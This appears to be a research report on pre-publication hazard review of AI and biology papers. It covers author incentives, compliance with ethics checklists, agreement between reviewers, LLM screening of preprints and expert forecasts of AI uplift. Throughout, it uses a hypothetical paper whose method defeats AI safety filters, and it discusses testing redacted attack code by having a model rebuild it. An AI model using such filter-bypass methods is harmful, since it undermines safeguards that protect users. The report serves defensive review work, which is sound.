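The author's position helps explain the gap between approving of review and acting on it. Suppose the filter paper waits eight weeks for a decision, and each week there is a 3% chance that another group publishes the same method. The chance that the team loses priority is 1 − 0.97^8, or about 22%. A doctoral student on the team might also miss a conference deadline just before applying for jobs. If the review prevents a crime, the people it protected will never know, so they won't thank the authors.

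AI tools may be making it riskier to wait for review. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one mathematician described presenting unfinished work to a visiting student, who then sent the head of the laboratory an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another respondent had become afraid to share ongoing work. These are individual comments from another field, but an author with such an experience could reasonably hesitate to send a draft to three reviewers and an outside expert.

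If a paper contributes to a disaster, people may trace the decision back to the reviewer who cleared it, but they don't see the benefit lost when a reviewer blocks a useful paper. In the earlier expected-value example, the filter paper had a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 5. A reviewer who expects all the blame for the harm but cares about only a quarter of the benefit would count the benefit as 2.5, which is less than the harm, and block the paper.

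That reasoning implies that reviewers will refuse too many papers, yet conferences hardly ever refuse papers on ethical grounds. This may be because conference reviewers are usually anonymous volunteers, and nobody is likely to blame them years later. A named reviewer at a company has more reason to fear blame but also has to work with the authors afterwards, so it is hard to predict whether a company reviewer will lean toward approval or refusal.

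A company benefits from describing a commercial hold as a safety hold, because staff may accept the delay more willingly and outsiders may even admire it. Google DeepMind staff who complained about an embargo attributed it to competition. If researchers come to believe that "safety" holds are usually commercial, they have less reason to report a real hazard in their own work, so a company that mislabels a few commercial holds could miss more of the dangerous papers.

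### What computer scientists say in interviews

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at 10 North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. The interviews were about unintended consequences, which include bias and offensive content as well as misuse. All 20 said researchers should consider such consequences throughout a project, but none did so unless a grant application, ethics board or conference required it. Ten admitted they did not spend enough time on the question, and another four said they spent none.

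The participants' main explanation was the pressure to publish quickly. One described a tendency to keep going for results rather than stop to think about consequences. An associate professor said that some AI researchers can start a project and have a paper written within three months. Eight weeks of review would lengthen that schedule considerably.

Many also assumed the problem did not apply to them. Some relied on their ethics board, although American boards may not consider long-range effects on society. A language-technology researcher thought anyone who wanted to produce fake news at scale would probably choose a different model. Others reasoned that work meant to solve a social problem needed less scrutiny. In 2024, the organizers of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, instead encouraged authors to describe possible adverse impacts because people who study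 ethical problems need to examine their own work too (*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative*, 2024).

Any trigger that relies on authors is seriously weakened when they assume that good intentions make their work safe. The filter team wants to strengthen filters, so its members might sincerely answer "no" when a form asks whether their work could cause harm. A factual question, such as whether the paper includes working attack code, leaves less room for this mistake.

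Eighteen participants had seen their own research have unintended consequences, and three had dropped a project or idea as a result. One of the three changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the work. Another recalled an adviser who turned down an idea at the start of the doctorate because people could misuse it, which was in effect an informal hazard review before the student had any results.

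Twenty interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Do and colleagues chose people whose work could lead to public products, so theorists may think about consequences even less. But the participants had little reason to exaggerate their own neglect, which makes their admissions more believable than their statements of principle.

### What authors write when a conference asks

Impact statements show what authors do when they must consider harm but face little penalty for doing it badly. In 2020 NeurIPS required one in every paper. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted every statement over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to see which authors had declined to answer.

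By this measure, 185 papers (10%) opted out, for example by writing only "Not applicable". Ashurst and colleagues found 74 of the short statements ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. Counting none of the ambiguous statements would have given a rate of 7%, and counting all of them 11%, so these judgements had little effect on the result. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers.

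Length can overstate engagement, since an author can fill 60 words with the benefits of the work. The average statement had 169 words, and authors wrote more about positive effects than negative ones. Ashurst and colleagues cite Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read 300 statements more closely and found that 24% discussed bias, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labour. Misuse seems to have received less attention than privacy. Across all 1,898 statements, "malicious" appeared 113 times and "privacy" 403 times.

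In a separate survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. An hour is plenty for a paper in pure theory, but it would be far too short for the filter paper, whose statement would require finding out what attackers already know.

NeurIPS stopped requiring a separate impact statement in 2021 but encouraged authors to discuss negative effects. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched that year's papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768, or 32.9%. They also checked a dozen of the papers without a match and found no discussion in any of them. That sample is small, but even if one in five of the papers without a match had contained a discussion, the total would have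 been below half.

The fall from about 90% to 33% is good evidence that many authors had written about impact only because they had to. But other differences between the two years could explain part of the fall. The statement began to count towards the page limit in 2021, although authors got one extra page, and the two research teams used different methods to find statements.

Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 statements from 2021. Of these, 14% mentioned malicious users, and 11% proposed some way to reduce a harm. Only five (2.2%) described a precaution the authors had taken. In others, authors left the problem to practitioners or future researchers, or argued that their paper added no danger beyond what its field already posed. In hazard review, that last argument is a claim about uplift, and authors can make it without checking whether it is true.

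Of the 96 ethics reviews from the same conference that Liu and colleagues read, 67% recommended adding material and 6% recommended removing some. One of the six suggested removals was an example attack, which a hazard reviewer might also want cut. Whenever authors replied, they accepted at least part of the advice. However, the conference verified the changes only when a paper's acceptance depended on them, and the sample left out 215 rejected papers whose reviews were not public.

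### Compliance with checklists

The checklist that replaced the compulsory NeurIPS statement asks whether the paper discusses positive and negative impacts. Authors may answer "no" or "not applicable" if they explain why. The guidelines, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), tell authors to point out any direct path to a harmful application and suggest precautions such as restricting access to a model or publishing defences alongside attacks. The question still appears in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (November 2026).

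EMNLP, a language-technology conference, published the checklists that authors completed for its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. They concluded that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. When authors answered "no" to a question, 44.9% of their explanations were empty, very brief or otherwise poor. In 6% of the checklists, the answers contradicted one another.

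Some of the 53% were surely right, since a paper on the grammar of a little-known language may pose no risk worth mentioning. The contradictions are harder to excuse because they suggest that authors did not read the form carefully. Authors may also see an advantage in ticking "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, though careful authors may both tick "yes" more often and write better papers.

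Researchers can treat free-form ethics statements as a formality. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) reports 1,317 labelled concerns across 1,580 ethics statements from language-technology conferences, so at least 263 statements had none. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of audio research, found that researchers often left statements out or used them without engaging with the ethics of their work. It argues that long checklists encourage authors to see ethics as bureaucracy.

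Jinnath and Zhao suggest a minimum word count for explanations. That would eliminate empty boxes, but the 2020 NeurIPS statements show that authors can write a paragraph without examining a specific danger. Having someone read a random sample of the answers and ask for evidence would probably help more.

### How researchers adapt

Researchers who dislike review, or want to avoid it, have several options. The evidence for each varies a lot.

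| Response | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choose safer topics | 22.7% of respondents to Kaffee and colleagues did so, and Do and colleagues interviewed people who had dropped ideas | Documented as a response to possible harm, not to a reviewer |
| Soften the text | Authors at Google rewrote a paper on recommendation systems | Documented |
| Fail to flag their own work | Authors often dismiss risks on checklists | Plausible, but the motive is unknown |
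| Publish through outside co-authors | Many papers have authors from both companies and universities | Mainly predicted |
| Move jobs | An economist left OpenAI after complaining of pressure on research | Documented in individual cases |
| Go to the press | Staff at Google DeepMind complained to a newspaper | Documented |

A hazard reviewer may want researchers to choose safer topics, but it is a loss when they abandon useful defensive work because they expect a long review. The surveys do not distinguish between these two cases. The scientists who said in the 2007 survey that worries about bioterrorism had changed their research could also fall into either case.

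Authors may fail to flag a paper because they want to avoid a delay, because they are careless, or because they sincerely think the method is harmless, and their answers on the form will look the same. An organization could learn something about the cause by comparing the answers with the papers. If authors mostly miss subtle hazards, they need better questions, but if they also deny including attack code that is plainly in the appendix, the organization has a problem with honesty.

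Outside co-authors provide a way around a company's reviewers, because a university colleague can post the paper without the company's permission. The opportunity is common, since 32% of accepted NeurIPS papers in 2020 had affiliations from both industry and academia, according to Ashurst and colleagues. Google itself proposed something similar in the Gebru dispute, when it told the authors to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Neither fact shows that researchers use co-authors to avoid hazard review, and a contract about shared work could prevent a co-author from posting without permission.

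In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked some respondents how they would react if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Of these, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. These figures are a poor basis for predicting how many researchers would leave over hazard review, because survey respondents don't have to act on their answers and few people would feel as strongly about a delayed paper.

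### Reducing the cost to researchers

A short review deadline reduces the risk that another group publishes first. If that risk is 3% per week, it totals about 6% over a two-week review and 22% over an eight-week review. The risk also affects whether authors flag their own work. If a paper is worth 100 points to its author's career, and the author loses them all when another group publishes first, the author loses an average of 22 points during an eight-week review.

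If the company audits 5% of unflagged papers and always recognizes a concealed hazard, the penalty for concealment outweighs the 22 points lost to review only if it exceeds 22 ÷ 0.05 = 440 points, more than the value of four papers. A two-week review lowers this threshold to 6 ÷ 0.05 = 120 points. Auditing 25% of unflagged papers as well, the maximum rate in the 2026 American life-sciences policy, lowers it to 24. Few researchers make such calculations, and many would flag a hazard regardless, but quick reviews and frequent audits let a company rely less on harsh penalties.

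A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when reviewers miss it. If their silence counts as approval, an overworked committee could release a dangerous paper by accident. Escalating the paper to a senior person with a few days to decide would spare authors an indefinite wait while preserving the review.

Review could also start earlier. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* suggests requiring the ethics statement when authors register their abstract, a week before the conference deadline. That might improve the writing, but a week is too late to redesign an experiment. Do and colleagues favour considering social effects from the start of a project and giving researchers case studies and tools to help. The evaluation of Stanford's funding-stage review comes closest to a trial of early review, but it had no control group.

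Researchers may hesitate to ask for advice if doing so reveals an unpublished idea. Do and colleagues suggest letting them preregister ideas to put a date on record before anyone else sees the details. A hazard committee could do this by keeping a sealed copy of the draft, or by publishing a digital fingerprint that proves when the draft existed without revealing its contents. Conferences would also have to promise not to reject a delayed paper as unoriginal because a rival published during the hold. Even then, the rival would probably get most of the early citations.

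Researchers need another way to get credit for work they don't publish. Do and colleagues propose that conferences publish reports on projects that researchers changed or cancelled after discovering a possible harm. This would suit a project with a biased dataset, but a report on a cancelled attack might show others what to look for. A confidential letter from the review committee to a hiring or promotion panel would be safer, though it would help only if the panel trusted the committee's judgement.

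Researchers who study harm are easier to credit when the paper is published. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, had the longest impact statement at NeurIPS 2020, at 4,337 words, and its list of contributions named the people who had analysed threats and ethical effects. The paper also won a best paper award, surely for the model, but the list gave the people who had studied the model's dangers a credit they could put on their CVs.

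Do and colleagues did not test their proposals. A company could test a deadline fairly cheaply by promising a random half of its research teams a decision within two weeks. After a year, it could compare how many papers each group had flagged and have someone outside both groups reread a sample of the unflagged papers.

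## Tests of whether reviewers agree and can foresee misuse

Shorter deadlines would make review easier for authors to accept but wouldn't improve the decisions. Reviewers may disagree, in which case the decision on a paper depends on who reads it. They may also agree and be wrong. Researchers have measured disagreement fairly well, at least in ethics review. Accuracy is much harder to measure because serious misuse is rare and investigators can seldom trace it to a particular paper.

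When two reviewers give opposite answers about a paper, one of them is wrong, so a pair who disagree about 20% of papers have an average error rate of at least 10%. Agreement is much weaker evidence about accuracy, since two reviewers with the same blind spot will miss the same hazards.

### Two committees reading the same papers

In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the reviewers and the area chairs above them did not know any papers had been duplicated. The submitting authors knew, but the organizers asked them to keep it secret. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes a similar experiment in 2014, when the conference randomly divided its reviewers into two groups and gave both the same 170 or so papers. The organizers mainly wanted to know how consistently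 committees judge scientific quality, but the 2021 experiment also produced a record of which papers each committee flagged for ethics review.

Bengio and colleagues report that, of 882 papers, one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, with only 3 in common. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers on average (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about 13% of the time.

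The committees gave the same verdict on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.6%, which sounds excellent until one notices that nearly all of those were papers neither had flagged. Random flagging at the same rates would have produced 95.0%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

(0.9558 − 0.9503) ÷ (1 − 0.9503) ≈ 0.11

With only three shared papers, this figure is very rough. Two fewer would have brought it close to zero.

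The small overlap also suggests how much each committee missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same method gives an estimate of 23 × 22 ÷ 3, or about 169, papers with ethical problems among the 882. That is surely too high, because the method assumes that every flag was correct. If a third of the flags were false alarms and the three shared ones were sound, the estimate falls to about 75, and each committee still missed around four-fifths of them. An estimate that rests on three papers is very uncertain, but it would have to be far off for the committees to have detected problems reliably.

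The inconsistency arose partly because 97% of the papers flagged among that year's 9,122 submissions were flagged by only one reviewer. A closer look therefore depended on the paper being assigned to someone likely to notice the problem.

The specialist ethics reviewers who examined the flagged papers agreed more often. When two of them read the same paper, both chose "no issue" for about 35% of papers, neither did for 39%, and they split on the other 26%. They agreed on about 74% of papers, compared with about half expected by chance. They agreed less often on whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue, giving opposite answers for about 35% of papers. The ethics reviewers also took part in the discussion of each paper, so some may have influenced each other.

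These results suggest that people are better at judging a possible problem once someone has pointed it out than at noticing it themselves. A company that wants more consistent review should therefore probably work on what triggers a review before it enlarges its committee. If a flag from either NeurIPS committee had been enough, 42 papers would have gone to the specialists instead of 22 or 23.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to hazard review. The NeurIPS flags covered copyright, consent, bias and plagiarism, and Bengio and colleagues do not say how many of the duplicated papers raised concerns about misuse. Reviewers might agree much more about instructions for a weapon than about whether a dataset is fair. But hazard reviewers also work with vague categories. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, judged that the idea of dual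 use had not clearly identified which research needs extra scrutiny. The American biosecurity board reversed its advice on the H5N1 papers, although the authors had revised them in between.

### Using language models to find the papers

Software that reads every paper might help if noticing hazards is the weak step. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tested this on 52,713 biology preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A keyword search for dangerous organisms, toxins and laboratory methods kept 2,361. The language model GPT-4.1 then scored the titles and abstracts of the most recent 1,000 from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria came from the categories of dual-use research of concern (DURC), three covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and five covered how much sensitive technical detail the abstract revealed. The model scored each abstract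 three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and flagged papers that averaged 3 or more on any criterion.

The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers (23.2%), but the keyword search had already removed more than 95% of biology preprints. If the 1,000 papers were typical of those that remained, the whole procedure would flag about 1% of biology preprints. That is still more than 25 times the rate at which Nature Publishing Group's editors had noticed dual-use potential in the papers they received.

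A high score shows mainly that an abstract deals with a sensitive subject. The model's instructions define a 3 as clear contextual evidence or partial direct evidence of a concern, so the choice of an animal often used in transmission studies can raise the score. One preprint that exceeded the threshold was about how a bat coronavirus might spread to people, which public health officials have good reason to study. Sharma and colleagues accept that a flag doesn't make a paper dangerous. A hazard reviewer needs to estimate uplift, but the scoring doesn't compare a paper with what attackers can already find.

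The model was also only moderately consistent with itself. Sharma and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. A common rule of thumb requires 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. Across the 17 criteria, GPT-4.1's alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, and about half the criteria fell below 0.67. Two of the lowest scores were for routes for making or obtaining a dangerous agent (0.33) and details relevant to turning it into a weapon (0.40). Hazard reviewers most want to find these details, but abstracts rarely contain them, so the model may have been guessing from very little and might do better with the full text.

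Changing the model affected the scores more than repeating the run did. GPT-4.1 gave the keyword-selected papers an average score of 1.16 across all the criteria, while gpt-oss-120b gave them 0.19. An organization that switched from GPT-4.1 to gpt-oss-120b and kept the same threshold would probably flag far fewer papers without deciding to be more lenient.

Sharma and colleagues checked that the method ignores irrelevant work. Random biology preprints without the keywords scored 0.02 on average, and random arXiv papers, mostly in other fields, scored 0.001. This is a rather easy test, because the model only has to tell virology from subjects like astronomy. Telling a dangerous virology paper from a harmless one is harder, and testing that ability would require comparing the scores with experts' judgements of the same papers. The study includes no large-scale comparison of this kind.

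The restriction to titles and abstracts matters even more for AI research. The filter paper's abstract would mention a method for defeating safety filters, which might be enough to get the paper flagged. But the decision about the paper depends largely on whether the appendix contains working inputs or only a table of success rates, and the abstract would not show that.

### Why most flags are false alarms

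Even a consistent screen would be wrong most of the time if hazardous papers are rare. Suppose that 1 paper in 1,000 is hazardous, and that a screen catches 80% of the hazardous papers and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 papers, it would produce these results:

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 3,996 | 4,076 |
| Cleared | 20 | 95,904 | 95,924 |
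| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 4,076 flagged papers are hazardous, so about 2% of flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the screen would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless papers.

The effect of a second check is easier to see in odds. Before screening, the odds that a paper is hazardous are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.04 = 20, which makes them about 1 to 50. If an equally good reviewer then reads the flagged papers and makes independent mistakes, a second flag multiplies the odds by 20 again, and the paper has about a 29% chance of being hazardous. More hazardous papers are missed, though, because both reviewers flag only 64 of the 100. In practice the second reviewer would see the first flag and share some of the first reviewer's assumptions, so the gain would be smaller.

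The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common hazards are among the papers screened. At a laboratory that studies attacks on safeguards, perhaps 1 paper in 50 would be hazardous, and 29% of the same screen's flags would be correct at the first attempt. A tool that is tolerable there could produce more false flags than a preprint server could handle. If 1 in 1,000 of the bioRxiv preprints were hazardous, at most about a tenth of the flags from Sharma and colleagues' method could be correct, even if it caught every hazardous paper.

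Whether it is acceptable for only 2% of flags to be correct depends on what a flag leads to. If an expert spends an hour on each flagged paper, finding one hazard takes about 51 hours of reading, which is a small amount of work. If each flag means an eight-week hold, 50 teams are delayed unnecessarily for every hazard found. Automated screening could therefore be a sensible way to trigger expert review, but it would be a very poor basis for deciding whether to hold a paper. Sharma and colleagues recommend a similar approach for biosafety committees, which could use scores to choose what experts read first.

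Auditing is difficult for the same reason. Of the 95,924 cleared papers, 20 are hazardous, or about 1 in 4,800. An auditor who reread 1,000 of them at random would have only a 19% chance of finding even one. Small random audits are therefore nearly useless when hazards are this rare, though they can help when hazards are fairly common. An auditor could instead concentrate on papers that narrowly missed the threshold, or on every cleared paper that releases attack code. Managers could also add a few invented hazardous manuscripts to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, which would test the reviewers without waiting for real harm to occur.

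### What reviewers could have known about three papers

Discussions of foresight return to a few famous papers, and it makes a great difference when the imagined reviewer sees them.

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published a paper on an altered mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people worried that someone could use the same approach to defeat the smallpox vaccine. *Dual-use decision making* credits this paper with bringing the dual-use problem to policymakers' attention. A reviewer of the original proposal would have seen a pest-control project, but a reviewer of the manuscript could easily have foreseen the misuse, because the paper reported the loss of vaccine protection and virologists knew that the two viruses were related.

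*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* reports that the Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing what it could create. This was a serious argument, since a warning about accidents works only if scientists hear it. But the decision was hard because the warning was itself the dangerous idea, so redacting the methods would have given limited protection. Two reviewers could have foreseen the misuse equally well and still disagreed about publishing.

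In the second case, scientists at a small American drug-discovery company reported in 2022 that they had set one of their models to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, it had proposed tens of thousands, some predicted to be as poisonous as known chemical weapons. The team made none of these substances, so the predictions remained untested. They had worked in the field for years without seriously considering this use, and did so only because a conference on chemical and biological threats invited them to speak.

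The misuse in this case was easy to foresee once somebody asked about it. A model that predicts toxicity so that chemists can avoid it contains much of the information a poisoner would want. The toxicity team at Stanford saw the danger in its own project after reading a few examples in a template. The company had lacked a reason to think about misuse, and a one-page form could have provided one before the work began.

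"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) is a much better example of research whose misuse reviewers could not reasonably have foreseen. It introduced the transformer, the network design that most language models now use, but tested it mainly on translation, including English to German. A reviewer who listed automated fraud or help with cyberattacks among the likely results would have been guessing.

A reviewer with different criteria might have stopped "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. It reported that the transformer trained faster than rival designs, and Conjecture later adopted a policy that presumes techniques for faster training are hazardous. A reviewer could therefore have foreseen that the paper would advance AI, though not that it would help anyone commit a particular crime. But such a rule would have been hard to apply in 2017, because many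 other papers also offered faster training or better results, and most of them had little effect. Even with perfect foresight, it isn't obvious that withholding the transformer would have been right, since people have done much good with it and another group would likely have found something similar.

Hindsight distorts all three cases, because people remember these papers for what followed. A fair test of foresight would mix them with ordinary papers from the same years and give them all to reviewers who did not know how things turned out. That is hardly possible with the transformer paper, which every reviewer in the field would recognize. The NSA's failure to spot the grant proposal that helped produce RSA is slightly better evidence, because its reviewers judged the proposal at the time, but people remember that case for its outcome too.

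### How well experts forecast

Studies avoid this problem when they record people's predictions before the answer is known. The most relevant one concerns uplift from language models. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks similar to those involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use language models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The 77 were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

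The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%. Perhaps virologists have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. Only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for replacing specialists with generalists on a hazard committee. It is still a reason not to rely on a specialist's impression of what a novice could do with a paper.

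The answers about overall risk varied far more. The forecasters' median probability of a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The disagreement in the earlier expected-value example, where reviewers whose estimates differed by a factor of 100 had reason to choose three different outcomes for the same paper, is therefore realistic. The forecasters' estimates moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. Sharing evidence could have a similar effect on a committee, although closer estimates are not necessarily better.

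The trial's result may already be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice on a planning step that needed no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 participants in the language-model group as getting through part of this step, but only 29 went on to use a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The experts who expected too much from AI in 2025 may turn out to have been wrong mainly about timing, and a reviewer who cleared a paper because of the 2025 trial would have good reason to review that paper again.

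Experts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of knowledge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 top forecasters thought that AI would not match a leading team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The median expert thought reaching this level would raise the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

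Forecasts about AI made in 2022 were too cautious as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 questions from a tournament with 169 participants. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists in the tournament had given an 8.6% chance of this happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI announced a proof of one (Chivers 2026, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*). This early success does not refute a 60% forecast for 2040, but if the experts had spread that chance evenly over the 15 years,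 they would have given only about 4% to the first.

Shorter forecasts have gone better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people's combined predictions for 2025 were about right on AI test scores but too low on revenue. This is a good argument for setting an early review date for every hazard decision, because people can sometimes predict developments six or twelve months ahead.

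In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend, but the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's. Reviewers could collect private estimates and start from the median, as long as they still discuss any extreme estimate.

None of these studies asked anyone to predict whether people would misuse a particular paper. A review office could begin to test this by recording reviewers' predictions with each decision. Misuse itself is too rare to score, because a reviewer who gave every paper a 0.1% chance of misuse might be right on average but unable to tell which papers were riskier. Reviewers could instead predict more common events that their decisions depend on, such as whether another group will publish the same method within six months, or whether the makers of a filter will fix it before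 an embargo ends. After 50 papers, the office would know which reviewers' estimates to trust.

### The argument that nobody can screen basic research

Some critics conclude from examples like the transformer that hazard review of basic research is pointless. COGR's objection to predicting misuse was in much this spirit. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Nobody can predict how people will use the results of basic research.
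2. Reviewers who cannot predict misuse cannot tell hazardous papers from harmless ones.
3. Restricting papers without being able to tell them apart does more harm than good.
4. Therefore, nobody should screen basic research for misuse.

The first premise holds for the transformer and probably for most theoretical work, but not for the mousepox manuscript or the toxicity model, whose stated results were one short step from misuse. The label "basic" is also a poor guide to what is predictable, since a paper can answer a fundamental question and still include a working tool.

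Reviewers can be useful even if nearly all the papers they flag are harmless, provided they do better than chance and the stakes are high enough. The second premise overlooks this by treating prediction as either accurate or useless. The imperfect screen described above was right about only 2% of the papers it flagged. For each 1,000 papers, it flags about 41. If an ordinary paper has a benefit of 10 units, blocking all 41 loses about 410 units. If the single hazardous paper would cause 5,000 units of harm, an 80% chance of catching it prevents 4,000 units on average. With these figures, blocking every flagged paper is worthwhile whenever a hazardous paper does more than about 51 times as much harm as an ordinary paper does good. This assumes that blocking a paper prevents the harm, which it may not if another group publishes similar work. Redacting a few details from each flagged paper would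 lose much less of the benefit than blocking it.

The third premise depends on the belief that research does more good than harm on average. If reviewers cannot tell which papers are dangerous, they can only publish everything or withhold everything, and publishing everything is the better choice only if that belief is true. COGR and most scientists assume it is, and in most fields they can cite a long record in support. MIRI started from almost the same premise but feared speeding up AI, so it kept its research private by default. This disagreement is about whether faster progress in AI is good, and better forecasts of misuse would not settle it.

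Much hazard review requires no prediction about the course of science, which is the most practical reply to the critics. A reviewer deciding whether the filter team should release its working inputs can paste one into a chatbot and see what comes back, without knowing what the method will lead to in ten years. Reviewers also don't need a long-range prediction to assess code that breaks into a system, a list of poisonous molecules, or a model that anyone can download and run.

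A review confined to ready-to-use material would have approved the transformer paper, and it would have done little about the mousepox result, where the idea itself was the hazard. Such a review also becomes less effective as AI systems get better at turning written explanations into working code. A reviewer who removes the code from the filter paper should therefore give the redacted draft to a current model, in a setting where nothing can leak, and ask it to rebuild the missing code. If the model succeeds in an afternoon, the redaction offers almost no protection.
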